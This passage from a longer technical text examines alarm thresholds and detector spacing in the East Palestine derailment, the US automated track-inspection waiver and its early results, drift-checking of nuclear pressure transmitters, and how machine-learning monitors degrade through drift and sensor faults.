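Suppose crews act on only half of the alarms at the middle setting, ignoring real and false ones equally. They then catch about 47 of the 100 faults, and the total cost rises from $61 million to about $530 million. If crews acted on every alarm at the high setting, the total cost there would be $202 million, making it the better choice even though the detector flags fewer faults. In that case, the high setting is cheaper once crews ignore more than about 15% of the alarms at the middle setting. A railway therefore needs to measure how often crews respond at each setting, as well as how often the detector is right.

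### The East Palestine derailment

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three of those tank cars broke open and fed a fire, and responders evacuated an area with about 2,100 residents for five days.

The train had passed a series of hot-bearing detectors, infrared sensors beside the track that measure the temperature of the bearings at both ends of each passing axle. According to FRA's July 2024 accident report, a healthy bearing usually reads 20 to 25°F (11 to 14°C) above the surrounding air. In a failing bearing, the internal parts rub together, and the heat breaks down the lubricant. Eventually the bearing seizes and the end of the axle overheats and breaks.

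Norfolk Southern's system sent an alarm to the crew by radio and to a monitoring desk when a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. In FRA's account, a reading between 170 and 200°F sent a lower-level alert only to the desk. The desk also received an alert if a bearing was 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of its axle, or if its temperature was climbing from one detector to the next. The thresholds were fixed, and the system did not use machine learning to set them.

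| Location | Miles before the derailment | Bearing temperature above the air | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring detector | 30 | 38°F | None |
| Salem detector | 19.5 | 103°F | Lower-level alert to the desk |
| New Waterford security camera | 4.6 | Not measured, but the bearing was glowing | None |
| East Palestine detector | 0.3 | 253°F | Alarm to the crew and the desk |

#### The alert from Salem

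When the train passed Salem at 8:13 p.m., the bearing was 65°F hotter than at Sebring, and the system correctly sent a "temperature spike" alert. One analyst, working a 12-hour shift from home, was monitoring alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network. The analyst told FRA that they were occupied with alarms from three other trains and did not notice the one from Salem.

The train might have continued even if the analyst had seen the alert. For a temperature spike, the procedure was for the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. It set no deadline for these steps, did not require an inspection, and did not route the alert to anyone else if the analyst failed to respond. Alerts for a bearing that ran hot at several detectors did require an inspection. FRA concluded that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident,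 and that the crew might have found the failing bearing if the Salem alert had required a stop.

This was a different problem from disbelief, because nobody had judged the alert to be false, but too many alerts can cause both problems. Suppose one analyst takes an average of 15 minutes to handle an alert, and alerts arrive at random, one an hour on average. If handling times also vary randomly, a new alert waits an average of 5 minutes before the analyst starts on it. If a lower threshold doubles the alerts to two an hour, the average wait triples to 15 minutes. A railway that lowers its threshold may therefore need more analysts, or it will lose some of the warning time it hoped to gain.

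#### The last minute

The East Palestine detector measured the bearing at 8:52:45 p.m., and the radio alarm reached the crew 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. FRA's timeline records the derailment at 8:54:23, just over a minute after the alarm.

*Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2024) gives three reasons why the crew did not have enough time: the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, Norfolk Southern's operating procedures and the distance between detectors. The NTSB, the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, also found that the decision three days later to release and burn the vinyl chloride in five tank cars was unnecessary and resulted from incomplete and misleading information from Norfolk Southern and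 its contractors.

FRA, the railway and the manufacturer tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found that they worked as intended. But the reading from Salem greatly understated the danger. The detector there recorded 103°F above the air temperature while a nearby security camera filmed fire and sparks coming from the same bearing. Fortune (2024), reporting on the NTSB's hearing, explained that heat can take some time to travel from a burning bearing to the outside surfaces that a detector can measure. Norfolk Southern had no access to the camera's footage before the derailment.

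For this reason, a railway should base its threshold on how often bearings with a given outside reading go on to fail before the next detector, not on how hot a bearing can safely become. If more than 0.1% of bearings that jumped to about 100°F above the air temperature failed before the next detector, the cost rule with the earlier figures would have justified a stop at Salem.

### Lower thresholds and closer detectors

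After the East Palestine derailment, the six largest US railroads promised to stop a train whenever a detector measures a bearing at more than 170°F above the air temperature, and to space their detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune judged that neither measure seemed likely to have changed the outcome.

The readings support that judgement on the threshold. The bearing measured 103°F at Salem and 253°F at the next detector, so any threshold between those values, including 170°F and 200°F, would have stopped the train at the same place. Only a threshold below 103°F would have stopped it at Salem.

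The promise on spacing has a similar weakness, because an average of 15 miles allows some gaps to be longer. The gap between Salem and East Palestine was 19 miles. A maximum of 15 miles would have put a detector within about 500 feet of the New Waterford camera, which filmed the bearing glowing at 8:46 p.m. An alarm there could have reached the crew about seven minutes earlier, with more than four miles left before the point of derailment, which is probably enough to stop a freight train. Nobody can know what that detector would have read, but if the bearing's temperature rose evenly with distance after Salem, it would have been about 220°F above the air temperature, enough to trigger even the old alarm.

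Spacing and thresholds therefore need to be chosen together. A detector ten miles after Salem would have read about 181°F on the same assumption. The new 170°F limit would have stopped the train there, but the old system would have sent another alert only to the desk. Botella and Cabral, of the engineering company Sener Mobility, compare national rules, detector spacing and alarm thresholds in Europe in a study that includes a cost–benefit analysis.

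Since 1 July 2025, the industry has also required railways to take a car out of service if a detector reads 170°F and they confirm that the bearing is hotter than others, according to the Association of American Railroads' *East Palestine Fact Sheet* (2026). The previous limit was 200°F. The association says the confirmation avoids too many false alarms, because sunny weather can heat the outside of healthy bearings.

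A separate part of AAR's rule treats a bearing as overheated when it is 95°F hotter than the other bearing on its axle. This probably would not have caught the bearing at Salem either, because the difference was only about 80°F if the other bearing was at the normal 20 to 25°F above the air temperature.

A limit low enough to catch the bearing at Salem might have stopped many healthy trains. To find out, a railway would have to count how many bearings reach 100°F above the air temperature each year and how many of those are damaged. For this kind of reason, the NTSB was cautious about changing the detector system. Fortune reported that the NTSB wanted more research and rules, since no federal standard covered where railways should put detectors or when the devices should raise an alarm. The industry has already adopted a lower threshold, but its benefit still needs research.

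### Trend rules and learned models

A trend rule compares a bearing's latest temperature with its earlier ones. It can raise an alarm for a bearing that is heating up quickly even if its temperature is still below the fixed limit. FRA recommended in March 2023 that railways consider using trends in real time to decide when to inspect a bearing. FRA (2024) repeated the advice and also stressed the need to follow proper procedures when responding to the data. Both notices are advisory, and FRA does not regulate the detectors.

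Norfolk Southern already had a trend rule, and it triggered an alert at Salem. It could hardly have done so sooner, because the nine readings before Salem ranged from 21 to 44°F above the air temperature, and the first was higher than the ninth. The temperature data therefore gave about 40 minutes' warning, which the railway could have used only if the alert had led quickly to a stop.

A learned model might find a weaker sign in the same data. Six of those nine readings were between 38 and 44°F, which is above the normal range for a healthy bearing but far below any alarm level. A model could compare them with the train's speed, the weather and the other bearings on the train, then estimate the probability of failure used in the cost rule. But the same readings might be common among healthy bearings. To find out, developers would need records from many bearings, including what was found inside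 those that crews removed.

A different kind of sensor may add more than a better model of the same temperatures. Acoustic detectors pick up the sound of damage inside a bearing, although FRA's accident report describes them as a newer technology used at only a limited number of places in the United States. FRA's 2024 notice notes the opportunity to combine data from different types of detector. Combining them helps because sunshine can heat a healthy bearing without making it sound damaged, so the two measurements are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

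Suppose a slightly warm reading is five times as likely from a faulty bearing as from a healthy one. With a base rate of 0.01%, that reading raises the probability of a fault to only 0.05%, so under the cost rule the train should continue. If an acoustic detector had already raised the probability to 1%, the same warm reading would bring it to almost 5%, and the train should stop. A fixed temperature limit can't distinguish these cases, but a programmed rule or a learned model can.

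The effect of these methods in service is harder to judge than their logic. AAR says that railways have expanded their networks of trackside detectors since the derailment. According to its 2026 fact sheet, the US train accident rate was heading for a record or near-record low, based on preliminary FRA data for the first 11 months of 2025. That rate covers accidents with many causes, including track defects and human error, and the 170°F removal rule was in force for only five of those months. The rate therefore can't show how much the lower threshold helped, or whether trend rules or learned models prevented any bearing failures.

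Even if a railway counted only derailments caused by bearings, it would take years to show clearly whether a new model had reduced them. If a railway normally has four a year, there is about a 24% chance that it will have two or fewer in the year after it installs the model, even if nothing has improved. The railway would get evidence much faster by opening the bearings that each method flags, provided it compares the methods at the same number of stops.

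## Replacing scheduled inspections with automated monitoring

In the earlier generator example, cancelling inspections because of a monitor left more faults undetected. Before changing its inspection schedule, an operator can estimate how many more faults it would miss.

### Warning-period arithmetic

Suppose a track defect is visible for 28 days before it could derail a train, and an inspector who passes it has a 50% chance of noticing it. If p is the chance that one check finds the defect, the chance that n independent checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With two checks a week, inspectors make eight checks in 28 days and miss about 0.4% of such defects. With one check a week, they make four and miss 6.25%, which is 16 times as many.

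The railway could add four automated runs that each catch 80% of defects. The combined miss rate would be 0.5⁴ × 0.2⁴, or 0.01%. But if the instruments can't register the defect, the miss rate stays at 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

| Checks in 28 days | Missed, if the instruments can register the defect | Missed, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Eight visual | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Four visual | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Four visual and four automated | 0.01% | 6.25% |
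| Four visual and one automated | 1.25% | 6.25% |

A single automated run doesn't make up for the four lost visual checks in this example, even for defects that the instruments can register.

Like alarms, checks are useful only if they leave time for a repair. If a crew needs seven days to fix the defect, only checks in the first 21 days help. Twice-weekly visual checks, six in that time, miss 1.6% of defects, while weekly checks, three in that time, miss 12.5%. Weekly checks can also miss a short warning period entirely. If a defect becomes dangerous after five days, at least one twice-weekly check will always fall within that period, but there is a 29% chance that no weekly check will.

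These figures assume that the checks are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. In practice, a defect that is hard to see on one check is usually still hard to see on the next. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding half of the defects on each check and a 10% chance of finding the other half. The average chance of finding a defect is still 50%, but eight checks now miss 21.5% of all defects and four miss 32.8%. Almost all the missed defects are the hard ones, so a different method of inspection may help more than another check of the same kind.

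A commuter train derailed at Toronto's Union Station on 2 February 2026. The screws across nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded, a kind of defect that repeated checks had missed, and the rail moved about 3.5 centimetres. According to CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), the transit agency's report found that visual inspections could not reliably show how firmly the screws held. The agency measured the track's geometry only once a year, and the derailment happened before the next test. More frequent measurements might have caught the rail's movement if it was gradual.

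### The US track-inspection waiver

US rules written in 1971 generally require railways to inspect busy main lines by eye twice a week. In *TGMS Waiver Petition*, filed in April 2025 for the Association of American Railroads (AAR), Gordon (2025) asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let AAR members replace some of these inspections with a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), a set of instruments on a locomotive or railcar that measures the position and shape of the rails as the train moves. The FRA (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025, for five years, and opened the waiver to all railways.

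| | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for making a geometry defect safe | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for the most serious geometry defects | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to the old schedule if defect rates are too high | After two consecutive months | From the next inspection week |

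FRA also refused AAR's request to cut how often an inspector must travel over each track from once every two weeks to once a month.

The deadlines apply to what FRA calls protecting the defect, which can mean slowing trains until a crew repairs it. They start when a qualified employee has reviewed the data, not when the instruments measure the defect. FRA requires a prompt review but doesn't specify how many hours it may take. If the review takes two days, trains could run at full speed over an ordinary geometry defect for up to three days.

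#### Defect rates that restore the old schedule

FRA divides track into classes with different speed limits. For the waiver, a geometry defect is a condition that would require lowering the track by at least one class, and a "multiclass drop" defect would require lowering it by at least two. A railway must keep geometry defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and multiclass drop defects at or below 0.1. It calculates both rates by the Saturday after a geometry run. If either is too high, the railway must resume twice-weekly visual inspections the next week and continue them until both rates are within the limits.

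Each railway proposes the groups of routes for which it calculates the rates, and a larger group can have more defects before it exceeds a limit. A group needs at least 1,000 tested miles to have one multiclass drop defect without exceeding 0.1 per 100 miles. According to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), published by BMWED, the union that represents track inspectors, the railway CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track in one group. A full run over that group could find four such defects on the same short stretch without causing any inspections to be restored.

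The limit for ordinary geometry defects is also far above CSX's starting rate. Its instruments found 60 of these defects in 26,730 miles of testing in April 2026, or 0.22 per 100 miles, so the rate could rise almost ninefold before the old inspection schedule returned.

Neither rate includes loose fasteners, rotten ties or cracked joints. If these defects became more common because inspections were less frequent, the waiver would not automatically restore the inspections. A faulty instrument that missed geometry defects would lower the rates. FRA has some protection against faulty instruments because it requires a record of whether the system was working during each run and may send its own measuring vehicles over the same track.

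#### Measurement and machine learning

The inspections that FRA credits under the waiver rely on direct measurement, and no step in them needs machine learning. Instruments measure things such as the distance between the rails and the difference in their heights, and software compares the results with fixed limits. A qualified employee then decides whether each reading over a limit is an error, such as a false spike at a frog, the V-shaped piece where two rails cross.

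Machine learning is more likely to be used in camera systems that identify missing fasteners or grade the condition of ties. The Federal Railroad Administration lists vision systems and tie grading among the extra technologies that a railway may use to demonstrate benefits, but they don't count toward the required geometry runs. The waiver's results will therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of machine learning. The waiver's main lesson still applies to machine learning, because a learned model can also replace an inspection that covers more kinds of fault than the model does.

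### Evidence from the test programmes

In 2018, FRA began approving tests in which the largest freight railways combined automated track geometry inspections with different visual inspection schedules. By October 2023, it had concluded that the automated system showed potential safety benefits. An advisory group of industry, labour and government representatives met 11 times to review the results but could not agree on a recommendation, and closed the task in March 2024.

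The tests were better suited to showing the value of adding geometry runs than the safety of removing inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration points out that several railways never went below the required number of visual inspections during their tests. Outside the tests, three commuter railways had experience with fewer inspections, under long-standing waivers for weekly visual inspection with a geometry run every three months, but they used staffed measuring cars and operated very differently from freight railways.

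The railway BNSF reduced inspections. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report, states that over two years of testing, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automated measurement with reduced inspections found 4.54 on the test section. BNSF used the results to argue that the technology was better at finding geometry defects, which is a narrower claim than being better at finding defects in general.

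If inspectors rarely notice geometry defects, halving their checks matters less for those defects. Suppose an inspector has only a 5% chance of noticing a geometry defect on each check, and the defect stays detectable for 28 days. Eight visual checks would miss 66% of these defects, while four visual checks and one automated run that catches 80% would miss 16%. Under the waiver, inspections could therefore catch many more geometry defects but miss more of the other kinds. Whether the waiver prevents derailments overall depends on how many defects of each kind there are and how often each kind derails a train.

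FRA refused similar requests from Norfolk Southern, in 2022, and from BNSF. *Automated track inspection goes national*, by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that supports the technology, reports that a federal appeals court found FRA's reasoning in the BNSF dispute "arbitrary and capricious". That ruling was about the agency's reasons for refusing, so it is weak evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

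### Objections and replies

The union BMWED argues that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human inspector. If those percentages are right and each visual check has a 50% chance of finding any given defect, the earlier arithmetic gives an overall miss rate of about 5% with weekly visual checks and one automated run, compared with 0.4% under the old schedule. But these percentages count all defects equally, however dangerous they are, so a missing bolt counts as much as a rail about to shift under a passenger train.

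Twelve US senators made a similar objection to AAR's original proposal in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025). They wrote that inspectors look for 17 kinds of problem besides geometry, including broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions, and that AAR had not explained how checking for these up to 75% less often would reduce derailments. They also objected that trains carrying hazardous materials could run over a known defect for three days. FRA partly addressed these objections by limiting the reduction in visual inspections to 50%, instead of about 75%, and shortening the deadlines, but inspectors will still check for those 17 kinds of problem half as often.

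AAR's main reply is that geometry measurements reveal the other defects indirectly. Mike Rush, its senior vice president of safety and operations, told the Associated Press that track geometry changes if components are not doing their job. This argument is reasonable for weak ties or sinking ballast (the stones under the track) if the rails move far enough, early enough, for a monthly run to measure it, but it is weak for a tree across the line or a joint that cracks a few days after a run.

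According to The Hill, Norfolk Southern said that its 18-month test brought improvements even in areas that the automated system can't assess, because inspectors had more time to spend on them. That is plausible, but four checks would each have to find 75% of defects to match eight checks that each find 50%. The railway also said that it would continue special inspections after storms and floods.

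Both sides can cite the 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train near Joplin, Montana, which killed three people. The NTSB warned in its report that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from a federation of transport unions, repeats this warning. But the NTSB also found that BNSF's inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. A legal minimum of two inspections a week does not ensure that inspectors have time to do them well.

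Whether the measuring trains cover every track is also disputed. *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), published by the partisan World Socialist Web Site, quotes an unnamed CSX inspector who said that dispatchers always send the trains down the same tracks, so two tracks in his territory never get a run. FRA's conditions should prevent that on main tracks and sidings by requiring a run at least monthly, but they exempt crossovers and diverging routes, where trains move from one track to another.

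### Use and results in 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026. BNSF followed on its southern territory on 5 April and was due to start on its northern territory on 5 July. CSX's start date was 1 July. BMWED confirmed that Union Pacific and BNSF had cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver was in effect, and estimated that nearly a third of the track of the largest US railways would come under the waiver in July.

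Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania. Trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October, but the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railway had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If so, fewer inspections could not have caused those derailments, and the record of that track can't provide evidence that reducing inspections is safe.

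Early defect counts seem to contradict the industry's claims. Progressive Railroading reports AAR's claim that automated inspection has identified up to 200 times more defects than visual inspection. *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), by the union BMWED, reports that inspectors found about 3,573 defects in the first month, almost eight times the 454 found by instruments. The union's web page gives lower first-month figures, which add up to about 3,170 and 247, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

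Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In CSX's data for April, before it reduced inspections, inspectors found 252 defects, none of them in the track geometry, while instruments found 60 geometry defects. Inspectors therefore seem to do better than instruments when all defects are counted, but not when only geometry defects are.

Even on track geometry, the evidence for the instruments is mixed. In the data BNSF submitted with its application, the union counted 10 multiclass drop geometry defects found by the instruments and at least 42 found by inspectors. CSX staff could not confirm 33% of the defects that its instruments reported. Some were probably false alarms. Others may have been real, because a geometry car measures the track under the weight of a train, and a rail that moves under load can return to its place before an inspector arrives.

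The union also reported more than 1,000 untested miles on BNSF and more than 100 on Union Pacific in the first month. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for multiclass drop defects, which should have restored twice-weekly inspections on those routes. Union Pacific divided 2,198 miles of track into ten groups, averaging about 220 miles each, and one serious defect in a single run is enough to exceed the limit.

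Three trains derailed in just over a month on Union Pacific track covered by the waiver, but without the causes or the usual number of derailments on those routes, this does not show that the waiver made the track less safe. AAR's claim that 2025 had the lowest rate of track-caused accidents on record doesn't settle the question either, because most railways still had to inspect busy lines twice a week that year. At best, the record supports using automated measurement in addition to those inspections.

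The waiver could produce better evidence. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes it as a way to expand field testing and collect data. However, railways choose which routes to include, and they can decline, as CSX did, to measure whether instruments find defects earlier or whether inspectors suffer fewer injuries. A stronger test would randomly assign similar routes to weekly or twice-weekly inspection, give both groups the same automated runs, and have a separate team closely inspect a sample of each.

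### Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have faced a similar choice with pressure transmitters, which turn pressure into an electrical signal. Operators use them to monitor the reactor coolant, and the reactor protection system relies on their readings. Technicians traditionally calibrate each transmitter once per fuel cycle, usually every 18 to 24 months, by applying known pressures and correcting any error. Most transmitters need no correction, yet the work takes time and can expose technicians to radiation.

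Plants usually have several transmitters measuring the same pressure, so engineers can compare them while the reactor runs. Suppose three transmitters read 15.50 megapascals and a fourth reads 15.62. The average is 15.53, and the fourth transmitter is 0.09 above it. If the maximum allowed deviation is 0.08, the operator schedules that transmitter for calibration and may postpone calibrating the others. This is conventional monitoring, although some versions use a learned model to estimate the correct reading from many related measurements.

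#### Shared drift

The comparison can't detect an error that all the transmitters share. Each reading is the true pressure P, plus a shared error c, plus that transmitter's own error dᵢ. Subtracting the average of all the readings removes both P and c, leaving only the difference between dᵢ and the average of the individual errors. If all four transmitters drift down by 0.10 megapascals, their readings still agree, but a protection system set to shut down the reactor at 16.40 megapascals wouldn't do so until the true pressure reached 16.50 megapascals.

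Shared drift is a common-mode failure that can happen when transmitters have the same design, age and surroundings, or when technicians calibrated them with the same faulty gauge. In 1990, the NRC issued a bulletin about Rosemount transmitters that could lose the oil that carries pressure to the sensing element. Several transmitters of the same model at one plant could have that defect, although they would not necessarily drift at the same rate.

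Comparing different kinds of measurement can reveal some of the drift that sensors of the same kind share. In the pressuriser of a pressurised-water reactor, water and steam are at boiling point, so the temperature determines the pressure. Near 345°C, a change of one degree changes the pressure by about 0.19 megapascals. A thermometer with an error of half a degree could therefore reveal a large drift shared by the pressure sensors, but could not reliably reveal one of 0.10 megapascals.

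#### The NRC's conditions

In 2000, the NRC accepted the general method in *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance*, a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research organisation. Under this method, technicians still had to calibrate at least one transmitter in each redundant group every fuel cycle, in rotation, and every transmitter at least once every eight years. Each plant also needed its own licence amendment and had to account for the uncertainty that monitoring adds.

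Rotation works because one calibration can test the whole group. If four transmitters agree and technicians find that one reads 0.10 too low, the other three probably do too. When technicians calibrate one of the four in each two-year cycle, each transmitter goes eight years between calibrations, but shared drift goes unchecked for only two. If they calibrated all four together every eight years, shared drift could go unchecked for eight years.

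Agreement at one pressure also doesn't prove that the transmitters are accurate at others. A reactor runs at nearly constant pressure for months, but the protection system must work when pressure is much higher or lower. In 2021 the NRC approved a newer method, from the company Analysis and Measurement Services, that also uses readings from startup and shutdown. Because transmitters could still drift together undetected, the NRC asked plants adopting the method to explain how they would apply a "backstop", a maximum interval between calibrations regardless of how well the transmitters agree.

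The NRC's approach tests the monitoring better than FRA's does. Each calibration compares a transmitter with an independent standard, so it checks the monitoring as well as the transmitter. FRA's weekly visual inspections cover the whole track, but inspectors notice so few geometry defects that the inspections are a poor test of geometry measurements.

### Conditions for returning to scheduled work

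Before reducing inspections, an operator should set the conditions for restoring them. These conditions need to cover a rise in reported faults, failures of the monitor, and faults that the monitor can't measure.

| Reason to restore the old schedule | On the railway | At the nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor has not done its work | A geometry run is late or skips part of a route | Readings from a redundant transmitter are missing |
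| Another check contradicts it | An independent measuring car finds a serious defect that a recent run missed | Calibration reveals an error although all the transmitters agreed |
| Faults outside its reach increase | Inspectors find more loose fasteners or cracked joints per mile | Another plant reports a defect in the same transmitter model |
| Conditions have changed | The line starts to carry heavier trains | Technicians replace the transmitters with a different model |

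The operator should restore inspections wherever the same weakness could exist. A missed track geometry run affects one route, but a software error that hid a defect on one route could hide defects on every route that uses the software. If calibration reveals shared drift in a group of transmitters, technicians should calibrate the whole group and any others of the same model and with the same history.

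An inspector or shift engineer should be able to restore inspections without a manager's approval, just as they should be able to switch off a model. Inspections should also resume automatically when a measured limit is crossed. The regulator should decide when an operator may reduce inspections, because the operator saves money by reducing them and so has a reason to read ambiguous evidence favourably.

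FRA's waiver only partly follows this division. A railway automatically returns to twice-weekly inspection when its defect rates are too high, and FRA can pause the waiver even for a railway that has met every condition. But the railway calculates the rates, and its own employee decides which readings are errors. FRA could check these decisions by comparing a random sample of the rejected readings with measurements from its own vehicles.

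Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from FRA. The *Secure Tracks Act*, introduced in both chambers, would require visual inspection at least twice a week on main lines built for medium or higher speeds. A legal minimum would stop a regulator from giving in to industry pressure, but it would also require two inspections a week even if a well-designed trial showed that weekly inspection with frequent automated runs was safer. Congress could instead require FRA to publish such a trial before allowing any permanent reduction in visual inspections.

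A railway that exceeds a limit under the waiver has to double its visual inspections from one week to the next. If it has already dismissed the inspectors or given them other full-time work, it may have to slow or stop trains until it can inspect the track.

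## Keeping the model accurate after installation

An operator that reduces inspections relies on the model to stay as accurate as it was in testing. But equipment and operating conditions change, sensors fail, repairs distort the records developers use to retrain the model, and an intruder may falsify readings. Any of these can make the model wrong while its software appears to run normally.

### Drift

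Drift is a gradual change in equipment, sensors or conditions that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. Researchers also use the word for sudden changes, such as the installation of a new pump. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in small local power networks, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift the inputs change, as when a hot summer brings air temperatures that were rare in the training data. In concept drift the relationship between inputs and output changes. For example, if a crew fits a larger cooling fan to a generator, its bearing runs cooler than before at the same load and air temperature. Engineers can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but they have to compare predictions with measured outputs to detect concept drift.

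Drift can cause false alarms or missed faults. Suppose a model predicts a bearing's temperature with a typical error of 2°C, and software raises an alarm when the bearing is more than 6°C hotter than predicted. About 0.13% of healthy readings then cause false alarms. If a new lubricant makes healthy bearings run 2°C hotter, that share rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as many. If a larger fan makes them run 2°C cooler, false alarms almost disappear, so an operator who counts only false alarms would think the model had improved. But a fault that adds 8°C now triggers an alarm on 50% of readings instead of 84%.

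In wind turbines, drift can be larger than the damage an operator is looking for. Buchberg and Nielsen (2025), in *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, say that software updates, sensor recalibration, part replacement and slow wear can all change a turbine's normal behaviour. In their earlier work, the largest loss of output from blade erosion was 2.12% over three years. Below full power, a turbine's output rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed, so if a wind sensor starts to read 5% low, the turbine appears to produce about 17% more than it should. They modelled 35 turbines and found that output had declined at 24 and improved at seven. Eroded blades do not recover by themselves, so the improvements more likely came from repairs or recalibrated sensors.

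#### A measured case from Munich

In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) measured how drift affected heat demand forecasts for an expanding district heating network in Munich. They trained eight model setups on data from 2020 and ran them from 2021 to 2024. They left one version of each unchanged and retrained another whenever a statistical test signalled drift. The table gives the average typical error as a percentage of average demand.

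| Year | Never retrained | Retrained after signs of drift | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 22.9% | 19.7% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 20.7% | 16.9% | 18.4% |

The unchanged models had almost the same error in 2024 as in 2021, so operators who monitored only that error would have noticed little wrong. Yet retraining would have cut the error by nearly a fifth. Comparing the unchanged models with a newly trained one revealed this, so operators should train a new model regularly, even if they don't intend to install it.

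Over the four years, retraining cut the error of one decision-tree method from 30% to 19%, but two of the eight setups became less accurate with retraining. More drift signals did not consistently mean a greater benefit from retraining. A drift signal is therefore a reason to test a new model before installing it.

This result is for demand forecasts, not fault alarms, and the main tests assumed perfect weather forecasts. It still matters for anomaly detectors that compare predictions with measurements, because less accurate predictions force the operator to accept more false alarms or set a wider alarm limit.

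#### When to retrain

An operator can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of drift. In *When to Retrain* (2026), a fixed schedule worked better after most kinds of drift. When conditions changed suddenly, it was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than retraining triggered by rising error, and when they changed gradually, it was 9.8 points more accurate. When conditions switched back and forth, the trigger was 4.1 points better, but that difference could be due to chance. Seasonal equipment most resembles this last case, in which the schedule had no clear advantage. The experiments used synthetic data and loan records, so they are weak evidence about pumps or power lines. Power forecasters already use schedules. For two of its data sets, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month and holds back the latest month of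 data to validate them.

Updating a model only on recent data can make it forget earlier conditions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a waterworks updates its detector on six months of warm-weather data, the first frost may cause a burst of false alarms. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) compares ways to prevent this, using 23 months of data from a regional grid. Some methods mix stored examples of past conditions with the new data. Another keeps the parts of the model that mattered most for earlier data from changing much.

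*Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) measures forgetting as the increase in error on the original training data after an update. Its method, which replays a small set of old examples, had the lowest prediction error at seven of ten wind farms. An operator can measure forgetting in the same way by running each updated model on data from the previous winter.

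#### Telling drift from a fault

The same change in the data can come from a fault or from a harmless change in operation. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) detects a leak by treating it as drift, then retrains its model on readings from around or after the alarm so that it can look for further problems. But if nobody repairs the leak, the retrained model may treat a leaking network as normal. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025), which monitors chlorine levels for signs of contamination, instead classifies a constant sensor error as drift.

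Software may not be able to tell why the data changed, so an engineer should find out before anyone retrains the model. Maintenance records often contain the answer. In *Sensor-Error-Robust Normal Behavior Modeling for Wind Turbine Drive Train Failure Prediction*, Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen list every wind turbine outage longer than seven days, because an outage that long typically means a crew had to replace a major component. The new component may run at different temperatures, so the model may need recalibrating.

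### Failed sensors

A biased sensor is always wrong by the same amount, like a thermometer that reads 10°C too high. A saturated sensor reads its limit when the true value is beyond its range, so a gauge with a maximum of 10 bar reads 10 when the pressure is 12. A stuck sensor keeps giving one value whatever the equipment does. Chesterman and colleagues also describe sensors whose error grows over time, sensors that are wrong by a constant proportion, and noisy sensors.

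Stuck and saturated sensors usually produce a flat line, which a simple program can detect. The program needs a rule for when a flat line is normal, such as when a flow sensor is reading a pump that is switched off. A biased sensor is harder to find because its readings still rise and fall plausibly. Engineers have to check its readings against another sensor, a physical calculation or a portable instrument.

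A bad sensor can hide a fault in a part it doesn't measure. Suppose a model uses air temperature to predict the temperature of a bearing. If the air thermometer reads 10°C too high, the model might expect the bearing to be 8°C hotter than it should be. A damaged bearing that is 8°C too hot then looks normal. If the thermometer reads too low, a healthy bearing can trigger false alarms. Chesterman and colleagues warn that sensor faults at wind farms can invalidate months of predictions.

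#### The TS-Fault benchmark

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 21 forecasting models respond to faulty input. It used six data sets on energy, electricity load and weather, with four fault scenarios and five levels of severity. Each model received 336 past readings and predicted the next 96, once from clean data and once from a corrupted copy. The study scored both forecasts against the same true future values.

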